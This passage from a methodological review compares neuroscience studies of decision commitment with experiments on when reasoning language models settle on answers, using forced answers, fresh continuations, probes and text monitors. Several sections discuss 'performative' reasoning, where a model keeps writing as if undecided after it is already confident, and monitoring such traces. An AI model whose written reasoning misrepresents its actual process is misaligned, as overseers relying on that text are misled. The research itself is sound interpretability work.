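The ramping model's second flaw was that it had an upper limit but no lower one, so when the evidence went against a neuron's preferred direction, the predicted firing rate sank towards zero. Real neurons usually level off at about 10 spikes per second. In *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) ran the original analysis on simulated gradual decisions, and it correctly classified all but one of the data sets as gradual. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated firing rates, which has nothing to do with how the decision forms, the same analysis strongly supported stepping. The real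 data were consistent with this explanation. The ramping model was the better fit for five of the nine neurons whose firing did fall close to zero, but for only four of the other 31.

Zoltowski (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and a more flexible link between evidence and firing. The ramping model then accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model. But for many neurons, the fitted ramp was so noisy that it was not clearly different from a series of jumps. Chandrasekaran, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2018), in *Brittleness in model selection analysis of single neuron firing rates*, describe a more general version of this problem, in which data generated under one theory fit a model of the rival theory better because of some detail in how researchers specified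 the models.

Better recordings later made it easier to tell gradual decisions from sudden ones. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2023) recorded up to 203 neurons at once and combined their activity into one signal for each decision. The signals wandered up and down and spread further apart over time, and their early and late values were correlated about as strongly as diffusion predicts. The signal also helped predict the monkey's choice and response time. This is good evidence for gradual accumulation across the population, although single neurons could still jump at different times and add up to a ramp, a possibility Latimer and colleagues had raised.

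Some animal decisions appear to end suddenly. Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, found a rapid change in the activity of hundreds of neurons while rats listened to streams of clicks. They used the neurons to estimate when each rat made up its mind, then checked the estimate against its behaviour. Only clicks before that moment influenced the choice. This check is much more convincing than a good fit, because the researchers did not use it to find the moment.

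Anyone comparing models of reasoning traces could repeat the mistakes of 2015. A trace often opens by restating the question, so a gradual model that has to start rising at the first token will fit badly even if the later reasoning is gradual. A gradual model that can't level off below a probability of 1 will also fit gradual reasoning badly.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues looked for jumps in confidence in reasoning traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The questions came from MATH-500, the 2025 AIME competition, the ZebraLogic set of logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence, measured as the probability of the answer's first token. They then rescaled the confidence so that 0 was its level without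 reasoning and 1 was its level after the full trace.

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, most of the rescaled values were close to 0 or 1. In 3,119 traces, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was a median of 4.6 times the second largest (95% interval 4.3 to 4.9). Scalena and colleagues conclude that a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, usually takes the model from having no answer to its final one. Both results come from one model on one set of problems. The other two models' confidence in answers they later dropped was noisier and often higher.

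The boundary's position varied with the questions but depended mostly on the model. It came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens for gemma-4 and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so the wording gave little sign that the answer had stopped changing.

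Many traces contained more than one change. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often gave a different answer with fairly high confidence (.69 on average) and later dropped it. On MATH-500, traces with such an answer averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final one. Different traces for the same problem also tended to include the same discarded answers. So even if each change is sudden, it is too simple to describe these traces as a single jump from "undecided" to "decided".

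### How much of the jump comes from the method

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes steady progress look sudden. The log-odds of an answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), have no such limits. If they rise by 2 at every sentence, the probability changes like this:

| Log-odds | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | .01 | .05 | .27 | .73 | .95 | .99 |

The middle rise, .46, is about twice the next largest. A steady climb in log-odds can just as easily produce probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. If the log-odds climb from −10 to 10 in steps of 1, 16 of the 21 probabilities are below .05 or above .95. The clustering that Scalena and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of a jump.

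Their ratio of 4.6 is much stronger evidence. A perfectly steady climb from near zero could produce that ratio only if the log-odds rose by at least 3.4 per sentence, multiplying the odds by about 30 each time. The answer would then go from about 3% to 97% in roughly two sentences, which is hardly gradual. A noisy climb is harder to rule out, because a moderately large random step in the log-odds changes the probability a lot near .5 but very little near .99.

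The choice of traces also matters. Scalena and colleagues excluded traces in which the model was already right without reasoning, and those in which its confidence in the correct answer rose by less than .5. A trace in which confidence rose from .20 to .65, for example, would be excluded. They sampled 16 traces for each of 500 problems, or 8,000 in total, and the figure of 4.6 describes about 39% of them. Slow or partial changes could be more common in the rest.

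They also define confidence in two ways, each of which can mislead. In the main text, it is the probability of whichever answer the model currently prefers, so the largest rise could reflect growing confidence in an answer the model later drops. An appendix instead uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Different answers, such as 420 and 49, may start with the same token, so the researchers removed traces where this happened.

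Even a real jump in the forced answer might only mark the sentence where the model writes the answer down. If that sentence is "So the total is 12", the model may have been moving towards 12 for some time, but once the number is in the text, it can answer the suffix by copying it. Cutting the sentence off just before "12" would help to distinguish a sudden decision from copying.

Scalena and colleagues tested the boundary by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces, moving each selected number up or down by 1 to 5. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers there. In the other they kept the whole trace and corrupted only the numbers after the boundary. The table gives the share of answers that stayed the same:

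| Share of numbers corrupted | Before the boundary, with the rest removed | After the boundary, with everything kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. The model still had a clean copy of all the reasoning that led to its answer when the errors came after the boundary, but it had no clean text to use when they came before it. A fairer comparison would also corrupt the early numbers while keeping the rest of the trace. The later text also had some effect, since corrupting half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

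Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found another problem with corruption tests. In worked solutions to 300 school maths problems, errors in the final third lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia deleted only the line that stated the answer, similar errors lowered it by just 4 points, so most of the original drop had come from changing the stated answer. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong stated answer, models with 7 billion parameters were almost never right, while one with 32 billion followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

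If the boundary sentence in an AIME trace states the answer once, corrupting 20% of the numbers will change that statement in about a fifth of the runs. This could explain up to half of the 39% of answers that changed, although it's unclear how readily gpt-oss-20b follows a stated answer. The test also can't distinguish a jump from a gradual build-up, because errors in the earlier text, which contains most of the work, should do more damage in either case.

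Scalena and colleagues also trained probes on a model's activations to classify whether it had no answer, a temporary answer or its final one. On MATH-500, the probes detected the final answer at or soon after the boundary in 92% of traces for gpt-oss-20b, 98% for Qwen3-14B and 62% for gemma-4. They identified the exact sentence in only 27%, 4% and 15% of traces respectively. Stopping gpt-oss-20b as soon as its probe detected a final answer cut token use by 39% and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row cut token use by 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy.

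The probes show that the activations contain information about the stage of the answer, and the probes worked on the other three task sets without retraining. But the researchers trained them on stages defined by the forced answers and a confidence threshold. A probe trained on three labels will give one of them even if the change is smooth, so its output can't confirm that the change was sudden.

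### A stricter test

A stricter test would start by converting each probability to log-odds, so that steady evidence appears as a steady climb. But log-odds exaggerate tiny changes near certainty. Going from .999 to .99999 adds 4.6, more than the 2.9 added by going from .50 to .95. The largest step in log-odds could therefore come long after the model is practically certain. To avoid this, the researcher can treat every probability above .99 as "at least .99" and every one below .01 as "at most .01".

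The next step is to fit a model with a flat start, a rise and a flat end to each trace. The expected log-odds at sentence *i* are

$$\mu_i = \begin{cases} a & i \le j \\ a + (b-a)\dfrac{i-j}{w} & j < i < j+w \\ b & i \ge j+w \end{cases}$$

where *a* and *b* are the starting and final levels, *j* is the last sentence before the rise, and *w* is the number of sentences the rise takes. A jump is the case where *w* is 1. Both levels and the starting point can vary from trace to trace, which avoids the two flaws in the original ramping model for neurons. A trace with a confident temporary answer needs an extra rise and fall.

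The comparison should also include a random climb, in which each sentence adds a variable amount to the running total. Otherwise, a random climb with one unusually big step could be mistaken for a jump. *Single-trial latent neural population dynamics in frontal eye field during decisions* instead estimates how many levels the signal passes through. A model with many levels and smooth changes between them best fit its recordings from another brain area, and the abstract presents this as support for gradual accumulation.

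The model with *w* = 1 is a special case of the model with a free *w*, so the free model always fits the same data at least as well. The researcher therefore needs held-out readouts, which are measured probabilities not used in the fit. One way to get them is to force an answer with three different suffixes at every cut, fit the models to the readouts from two suffixes, and see which model best predicts the readouts from the third. All three suffixes follow the same text, so this tests the shape of the change within a trace. Testing whether most traces change this way requires more problems.

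Cuts after every sentence can't show how fast the change happens inside a sentence. If *w* is 1, the researcher can cut the saved trace every few tokens within the boundary sentence. The probability may rise gradually through the sentence or jump at the number that states the answer.

Finally, the researcher should simulate what a gradual process would produce under the same rules by generating thousands of artificial traces from the fitted gradual models. These traces should have the same lengths and amount of noise as the real ones. The researcher then converts them back to probabilities, drops those that start with the right answer or gain less than .5, and divides the largest rise in each remaining trace by the second largest. A real ratio of 4.6 is good evidence for jumps if the median ratio in the simulations is around 2, but very weak evidence if that median often reaches 4.

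Simulated jumps need to go through the same analysis, to check that it can detect them. Both sets of simulations should include the features of real traces that complicate the analysis, such as temporary answers and final levels well below certainty. Latimer and colleagues also tested their method on simulated ramps, but those ramps lacked the late firing that misled the analysis of real neurons.

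## Testing whether the answer could still change

Forcing a model to answer shows what it would answer at that point, but the model is committed only if further reasoning would very rarely change that answer. Psychologists test whether a decision is still reversible by telling people to cancel an action they are preparing, or by watching for corrections after they have started to move.

### Stopping an action already under way

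In a stop-signal task, people respond to a stimulus as quickly as they can, for example by pressing one of two keys. On a minority of trials, a tone plays soon after the stimulus as a signal to withhold the response. They don't know which trials will have a tone. They usually stop if it comes early but respond anyway if it comes late.

Logan and Cowan (1984) explained this as a race between a stopping process, which the tone starts, and the processes that lead to the action. If the stopping process finishes first, the person does not respond. Otherwise, the person completes the action. Noticing an error can also start the stopping process.

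A successful stop leaves no response to time, so researchers use the race model to work out how long stopping takes. Suppose the tone comes 250 milliseconds after the stimulus and people fail to stop on 40% of those trials. According to the model, these are the trials with the fastest 40% of responses. If 40% of ordinary responses come within 450 milliseconds of the stimulus, stopping must finish at about 450 milliseconds, so it takes about 200 milliseconds.

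The calculation assumes that the tone does not change the speed of the response it is meant to stop. *Evaluating the Independent Race Model for the Stop Signal Paradigm* (Bissett, 2014) reports that this assumption fails when the tone comes very soon after the stimulus. Estimates based on early tones are therefore less trustworthy.

### The point of no return

*The Point of No Return in Choice Reaction Time* (Osman, Kornblum and Meyer, 1986) divides reaction time into a controlled stage, when people can still cancel the response, and a ballistic stage, when they can no longer stop it. Osman and colleagues wanted to know which stage gets longer when a task is made harder in a particular way.

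Suppose non-words delay the point of no return by 60 milliseconds compared with words. The tone can then come 60 milliseconds later for non-words and be just as effective. If reaction time also rises by 60 milliseconds, the whole delay came before the point of no return. If it rises by more, the extra delay came afterwards. Osman and colleagues adjusted the timing of the tones for each person, moving them earlier after a failure to stop and later after a success. They then compared the change in reaction time with the change in the average timing of the tones at which people failed to stop:

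| What slowed people down | Change in reaction time | Change in tone timing | Delay after the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-words instead of words | 58 ms | 65 ms | None detected |
| A different letter from the previous trial | 58 ms | 34 ms | 24 ms |
| The same, in a further experiment | 51 ms | 22 ms | 29 ms |
| Letters that look alike | 55 ms | 62 ms | None detected |

Recognising the stimulus therefore seems to happen while people can still stop, whereas repeating a response also speeds up the stage they can't cancel. Each experiment had only six to ten students. A change of letter may also have slowed people's reaction to the tone, which would produce the same pattern. The results for letters that look alike make this less likely but don't rule it out.

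People can also cancel movements they initiate themselves. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a study in which a computer detected brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement and immediately showed a stop signal. People could cancel the movement until about 200 milliseconds before it began. That figure summarizes many trials. The point of no return probably varies from trial to trial, and it may be impossible to tell whether it has passed on a given trial.

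### Changing one's mind during a movement

People sometimes reverse a decision after they have started to act on it. In *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009), three people judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and moved a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On most trials the hand went straight to a target, but on some it set off towards one target and then curved to the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake, and all three people were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start.

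The extra accuracy could not have come from new dots, because participants saw none after they began to move. The researchers estimated non-decision time, the sensory and motor delays outside the decision itself, at 300 to 400 milliseconds. The last dots therefore appeared too late to affect the initial choice, but the brain could still use them afterwards. Random fluctuations in the dots supported this account. Early fluctuations tended to favour the initial choice, and on trials with a change of mind, fluctuations just before the hand moved tended to favour the final choice.

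Resulaj and colleagues extended the diffusion model to fit these results. In the extended model, evidence continues to accumulate for a short time after it reaches the first threshold and the hand starts moving. The person switches only if the evidence reaches a second threshold on the other side. A version without the second threshold, in which people followed the balance of all the evidence at the end, predicted too many changes and predicted that they would happen too late.

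Even a decision that has triggered an action may not be final. A model's forced answer is weaker evidence of commitment than such an action, because the model would not have answered at that moment without the interruption. A later change also has a different cause in a model. The model has already received all the evidence when it answers, so a later change comes from computation it had not yet done.

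### Fresh continuations

To test whether a model could still change its answer, a researcher can draw many fresh continuations from one cut, without adding an end-of-thinking marker, and count how often they end with the current answer. The test uses many continuations because the original ending is only one of those that could have followed.

Psychologists have to estimate the point of no return from many trials, while fresh continuations give an estimate for a single trace. A stop signal tests whether people can cancel an action when told to, whereas fresh continuations test whether the model changes its answer unprompted. The closest counterpart to a stop signal would be to insert text into the trace that gives the model a reason to reconsider.

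The model should choose tokens the same way it did for the original trace. If it always picked the most probable token, all continuations from a given cut would be identical, and the answer would look fixed at every cut. The token limit matters too. Zhou and colleagues drew continuations from 12 points where the current answer was correct but the original trace had ended wrong. In one version, they counted continuations that ran out of tokens without an answer as failures. 76% of continuations ran out this way, and only 16% ended correct. In a later version with a different token limit, they forced an answer from any continuation that ran out, and 50% ended correct.

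### The current answer and the eventual answer

Zhou and colleagues compare two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The first, π, is the probability that the current answer is correct. The second, Φ, is the probability that the model will end with a correct answer if it continues.

Suppose Φ is .50 in two traces, but π is .75 in one and .25 in the other. Stopping would raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points in the first trace and lower it by 25 in the second. A tool that predicts only whether the model will end up correct would give .50 for both, so a researcher could not use it to decide when to stop.

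Watching how the prediction changes would not help either. An exact forecast already allows for everything the model might write next. For example, if Φ is .70 and the next paragraph is equally likely to raise it to .90 or lower it, the lower value must be .50, because the two have to average .70. If they averaged .60, the forecast of .70 would have been too high to begin with. In general,

$$E[\Phi_{t+1} \mid \text{trace up to } t] = \Phi_t$$

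Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Even if further reasoning is likely to ruin a correct answer, Φ will not drift downwards in a predictable way, because it is already low. The value that can drift predictably is π. As long as the forced answer at the end of the trace is the same as the final answer, the gap between the two probabilities is the total change in π still to be expected:

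$$\Phi_t - \pi_t = E\left[\sum_{s \ge t} (\pi_{s+1} - \pi_s) \,\middle|\, \text{trace up to } t\right]$$

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap using traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH-500. In each trace, they looked for the first correct forced answer within 2,048 tokens, regardless of how the trace ended. This gave 379 points, and they sampled four new continuations from each.

Continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the 379 points, all four continuations ended with the correct answer. At 13 points, at least two of the four ended with a wrong answer, including three points where all four did.

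A few problems accounted for most of the risk of losing a correct answer. New continuations from the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% for all the other points. In the separate experiment on those 12 points, the researchers drew eight continuations from each. At two points all eight ended correct, so the original wrong ending was probably due to chance. At two others none did. The forced answer was correct at all four of these points, so it was not enough on its own to predict which answers would last.

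### The misleading hint

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the model abandon a correct answer. At 90 of the 379 points, they added text saying that the model had made an error earlier and that the correct answer was a particular number. This number was wrong, and was usually one the model had given for the same problem in another trace. For comparison, at 96 points they added a statement that the answer was incorrect and that the model should start again, without naming another answer.

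| Text added to the trace | Forced answers that were correct | Continuations that ended correct | The same without the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General doubt | 91.7% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| Doubt with a wrong answer | 32.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% |

Right after the hint, 64.4% of forced answers gave the wrong number it had suggested. When the model continued reasoning, it ended on that number only 5.0% of the time. Expressing general doubt barely changed the forced answers, so the effect came mainly from naming a wrong answer. The model probably copied the latest stated answer when it had to respond at once, but rejected it when it could check it first.

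In most cases where the hint changed the model's forced answer, its eventual answer stayed the same. A change in the forced answer is therefore not enough to show that the hint has permanently changed the model's decision.

The continuations can also change while the forced answer stays the same. Suppose the forced answer is 12 at two neighbouring cuts, but between them the model writes that it forgot to consider negative numbers. The share of continuations that end at 12 might fall from 95% at the first cut to 40% at the second. Only the continuations would show that the answer had become more likely to change.

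The hint experiment tested one small model on mathematics problems, where answers are often easy to check. A model might recover less often on questions of judgement, or with fewer tokens left.

### How many continuations a test needs

Researchers can count a model as committed to its current answer when at least 95% of continuations end with that answer. The threshold is a choice, so a researcher studying homework problems might accept 90%, while someone monitoring an agent that can delete files might want 99%.

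The number of continuations depends on how sure the researcher wants to be. If the true rate of agreement is *p*, the chance that all *n* continuations agree is *p*ⁿ. To keep the chance of wrongly passing an answer whose true rate is 95% or lower to at most 5%, we need

$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

Fifty-nine continuations must therefore all agree. For a threshold of 90% the number is 29, and for 99% it is 299.

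A rule that allows no exceptions will often reject answers that really are committed. If the true rate is 99%, at least one of 59 continuations will disagree 45% of the time. Drawing more continuations and allowing a few to disagree makes the test fairer, with the same 5% limit on wrong passes:

| Continuations | Disagreements allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 99% |
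|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 96% |

Smaller samples give little information about a single point. When all eight continuations agreed, Zhou and colleagues' 95% interval for the true rate ran from 68% to 100%. If only four were sampled and all agreed, a true rate of 50% would be hard to rule out. Their 379 points give a good estimate of the average loss but don't show that any one of the 348 points without a loss meets a 95% criterion. In the invented seven-step trace, 19 of 20 continuations (95%) reached D at step 6, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%.

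Fresh continuations also use many more tokens than forced answers. If each one runs for another 2,000 tokens, 59 of them take 118,000 tokens, and testing 40 cuts in one trace would take about 4.7 million. A researcher can avoid most of this generation by stopping the test of a cut as soon as too many continuations disagree. If only half of them agree and the rule allows no exceptions, the test stops after two continuations on average.

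Testing many cuts gives an uncommitted answer several chances to pass by luck. When a cut passes, the researcher should draw a new set of continuations there and judge the cut by the new set alone. Testing a few later cuts is also worthwhile, because the rate of agreement can fall again if the model generates a reason against its answer.

### What the text after commitment does

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example of a model that keeps writing after its answer settles. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and Qwen3-32B had to work out how old the elder will be in ten years. It reasoned for 1,060 tokens. These were its forced answers:

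| Tokens kept | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The correct answer is 109. The first two forced answers were both 99, which is the elder's present age, so the model may already have done most of the calculation and left out the last step. Dong and colleagues describe the second half of the trace as confirming the answer.

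Checking an answer can be useful even if it seldom changes the answer. Suppose 90 of 100 current answers are correct, and the model checks them all. It corrects five of the ten wrong answers and spoils one of the correct ones. The check changes only six answers, but it cuts the errors from ten to six. The answers in the other 94 traces stay the same, though nobody could have known beforehand which traces those would be.

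In the hint experiment, the model recovered from the wrong number only because it could continue reasoning, which shows that later text can also keep the final answer correct. Smaller lapses may occur naturally. In 40 of the 367 traces in Zhou and colleagues' main set for the 1.5B model, the forced answer changed from correct to wrong at some point, but most of those traces still ended with the correct answer.

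One way to test whether a model is really checking its answers is to compare how often fresh continuations overturn wrong and correct answers. In the example with 100 answers, the check overturned 50% of the wrong answers and about 1% of the correct ones, so it clearly distinguished between them. If a model overturned both equally often, its checking would be no better than changing answers at random. If it overturned neither, the checking text might still serve another purpose, such as preparing an explanation for the user.

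Fresh continuations can show that the outcome was fixed, but not whether the text describes the model's process accurately. In the ages problem, the text up to token 512 may well have produced the answer, because the forced answer was still wrong at token 384. The text after token 512 can't have produced the answer the model gave at that point, but it could be an accurate record of a check. It would be unfaithful if it presented the answer as undecided when the model was already sure, or gave reasons that played no part.

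### How much early stopping can gain

If models sometimes drop a correct answer as they continue, stopping them earlier could in principle raise accuracy. But it can also stop a model before it finds the correct answer. The change in accuracy is the share of questions gained by stopping early minus the share lost.

Zhou and colleagues measured the most that any stopping rule could gain on their traces and cuts by using a rule with access to the correct answers. The rule ended each trace at its first correct forced answer, or let it run to the end if there was none. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7B model, and both used 39% fewer tokens.

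These gains of 1.8 and 2.5 percentage points come from small samples, with two rescued traces out of 110 and two out of 80. The 95% intervals run from 0 to 4.5 points and from 0 to 6.2. The rule may also have missed answers that were correct only briefly, because the models were forced to answer only every 512 tokens. Still, this limit on the gains is consistent with the continuation experiment, in which models seldom lost a correct answer.

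Real stopping rules did worse than full reasoning. Zhou and colleagues tested 44 settings on the 1.5B model and 21 on the 7B model, and none raised accuracy while saving tokens. Stopping when two forced answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy to 65.5% and 61.3%. They could not test rules based on confidence because they had not saved the answer probabilities.

The practical benefit of early stopping is therefore less computation. Dong and colleagues limit the share of questions that a stopping rule may lose, and use questions with known answers to check that the rule stays within that limit. With a limit of 5%, the smallest fixed token budget that met the limit saved 33.6% of Qwen3-32B's tokens on school arithmetic problems. A rule trained on the model's forced answers and their probabilities saved another 17.0 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, the same kind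 of rule saved 14.3 percentage points less than a fixed budget.

A rule that is safe on one kind of question may not be safe on another. When Dong and colleagues set up a rule on one set of questions and used it on a different set, it lost more than the 5% limit of questions in 18 of 44 combinations. When they set it up again with questions from the new set, the losses were within the limit every time.

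## Comparing forced answers with signals inside the model

A model produces a forced answer because a researcher asks for one. To find out whether the answer was already present before the request, the researcher can look for it in the model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. Psychologists similarly compare behaviour with brain activity recorded while a person or animal is still deciding.

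### A response in preparation

About a second before someone moves a hand, the electrical potential over the scalp slowly starts to become more negative. The change is at first equal over both halves of the brain, then becomes larger on the side opposite the hand. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* explains that researchers subtract the signal on the same side as the hand from that on the opposite side. The result is the lateralised readiness potential, which shows which hand the brain is preparing to move. According to Eimer (1998), research groups in Groningen and Illinois introduced it independently in 1988.

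*Disentangling stimulus and response compatibility as potential sources of backward crosstalk* describes using the start of this potential to divide reaction time into the part before the brain prepares a particular hand and the part after. If a harder task delays both the start of the potential and the key press by 40 milliseconds, the extra time falls in the first part.

The potential can also show preparation for a response that never happens. Osman, Bashore and colleagues (1992), in *On the Transmission of Partial Information*, used stimuli in which one feature indicated which hand to use and another indicated whether to respond at all. On trials that called for no response, people didn't move, but the potential still shifted towards the indicated hand. Their brains had begun preparing that hand before they finished deciding whether to respond. The experiment used no interrupting tone,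 so this evidence of partial information isn't open to De Jong's objection that the tone may speed up the decision. Coles, Gratton and Donchin (1988), in *Detecting Early Communication*, had already argued that such early preparation counts against theories with a single decision.

In 1988, however, De Jong and colleagues found that preparation sometimes starts only after people have fully identified the stimulus. *A psychophysiological investigation of the selection and the use of partial stimulus* (Smid, Böcker and colleagues, 1996) compared explanations for the conflicting results. The evidence suggested that people pick up partial information but don't always use it to prepare a response, so a missing potential doesn't prove that they lack the information.

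An early potential may also reflect a bias. In *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions*, a cue indicated which response was worth more. About 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, the potential shifted towards the more valuable response, even when that response was wrong. It turned towards the correct response at about 150 milliseconds. A researcher who looked only at the first shift would have mistaken the bias for a judgement about the stimulus.

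### Deciding before the evidence ends

In *Bounded Integration in Parietal Cortex Underlies Decisions*, Kiani, Hanks and Shadlen (2008) studied when a decision ends. Two monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. The dots appeared for a random time between 80 and 1,500 milliseconds. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets at a signal that came either as the dots vanished or 500 to 1,000 milliseconds later.

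If the monkeys had used all the evidence, the weakest motion they could reliably judge would have fallen in inverse proportion to the square root of viewing time, halving when the time quadrupled. Their performance followed this pattern up to about 420 milliseconds, but improved much less with longer viewing. Either early evidence was leaking away, in which case the latest evidence should matter most, or the monkeys had often already decided and were ignoring the rest, in which case the earliest evidence should matter most.

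To test this, Kiani and colleagues added a brief pulse of weak leftward or rightward motion at a random moment in each of one monkey's trials. When the dots stayed on for more than 700 milliseconds, pulses that began in about the first 360 milliseconds biased the choice, and later ones had no detectable effect. Pulses remained effective for longer when the dots' motion was weak. A threshold would explain this, because weak evidence takes longer to reach it, but a fixed time limit on the use of evidence would not.

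The researchers also recorded 51 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area. When the dots lasted under 200 milliseconds and the monkey could answer at once, firing rose faster on trials with faster responses. This link disappeared when the signal to answer came after a delay or the dots lasted more than 700 milliseconds, as expected if the monkey had already decided. The link was weak on single trials. For dots with no overall direction, response time had a correlation of .16 with the moment a neuron's firing crossed an estimated threshold.

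These results support the hidden thresholds that Ratcliff inferred from people's responses, and they don't depend on fitting response times. *Transient Oscillations of Neural Firing Rate Associated With Routing of Evidence* also uses thresholds to explain decisions, whether the monkey or the experimenter controls the timing.

### Reading an answer from the activations

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To train a probe, a researcher collects hidden states from many traces and labels each one with its trace's final answer, which the probe learns to predict. Scalena and colleagues, however, defined their labels partly from forced answers, so their probes can't serve as an independent check on forced answers.

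A linear probe reads the hidden state of one token. An attention probe reads all the tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each. In a simple version,

$$w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q \cdot h_j}}, \qquad \text{scores} = W \sum_{i \le t} w_i h_i$$

where *h*ᵢ is the hidden state of token *i*, *t* is the latest token, and training sets *q* and *W*. The result is one score for each answer option.

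The logit lens needs no training. A model normally converts the hidden state at its last layer into probabilities for the next token, and the lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer ℓ:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

Here *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary. If the model is about to write "B", the lens might give B a probability of .05 at layer 10, .30 at layer 20 and .90 at the last layer, which shows a provisional answer developing within a single forward pass. But the lens shows a prediction of the next token, so if a model has computed the answer 16 but is about to write "therefore", the lens may give 16 a probability near zero.

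### Three measures on the same traces

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes, forced answers and a text-reading monitor on the same traces from DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions all had four options and came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which is much harder.

The researchers trained attention probes on MMLU traces cut at random points, using the model's own final answer as the label. They tested the probes on 528 other MMLU questions and 157 GPQA questions. To force an answer, they closed the reasoning, opened an answer field and compared the probabilities of the four letters. The monitor, another language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and predicted which option the model would choose, or answered "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.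 The researchers instructed it not to solve the question itself.

On MMLU, the probes and forced answers matched the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how steeply the accuracy of each method rises over the trace:

| Traces | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
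|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | .417 | .505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | .012 | .010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | .435 | .334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | .227 | .185 |

If the monitor's accuracy rises from 50% to 95% while the probe's rises from 90% to 95%, the difference between the two increases is about .40. A value near zero means only that the two rise at about the same rate, so curves that stayed 40 points apart throughout would also have a value of zero. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. By their measure, models do this much more on easy questions, though for GPT-OSS the difference on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones.

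Some of the early gap probably arises because the monitor was instructed to answer "N/A" when in doubt, while forced answers include lucky guesses. A fairer comparison would make the monitor choose a letter too and report its abstentions separately.

Probes also predicted the final answer more accurately in larger models. Their accuracy on MMLU, averaged over the whole trace, was 88% for DeepSeek-R1, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs, and 55% for one with 1.5 billion. The smaller models had to work out more of their answers in writing.

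Neither the probe nor the forced answer was consistently more accurate. When they disagreed early in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, the forced answer was right more often, but the probe was right more often for GPT-OSS on MMLU. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probes did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forced answer may rely too much on whatever the model is calculating at that moment. They also suspect that smaller models handle abrupt endings badly, which is one of the suffix effects described earlier.

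The probes also helped show when changes of mind in the text were real. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and stayed there. Those traces contained about half as many reconsiderations, realisations and corrections per step as the others. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe's prediction, but for GPT-OSS they tended to come before such shifts, and the results changed with the size of the window the researchers used.

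High confidence from a probe does not establish that a model has committed to an answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of Python 3 code. After it had considered each option, the probe was about 90% confident in B, which would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions and the model changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed with it. A well-calibrated probe should be wrong about one time in ten when it is 90% confident, which is too often for a strict test of commitment.

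### A layer-by-layer reading

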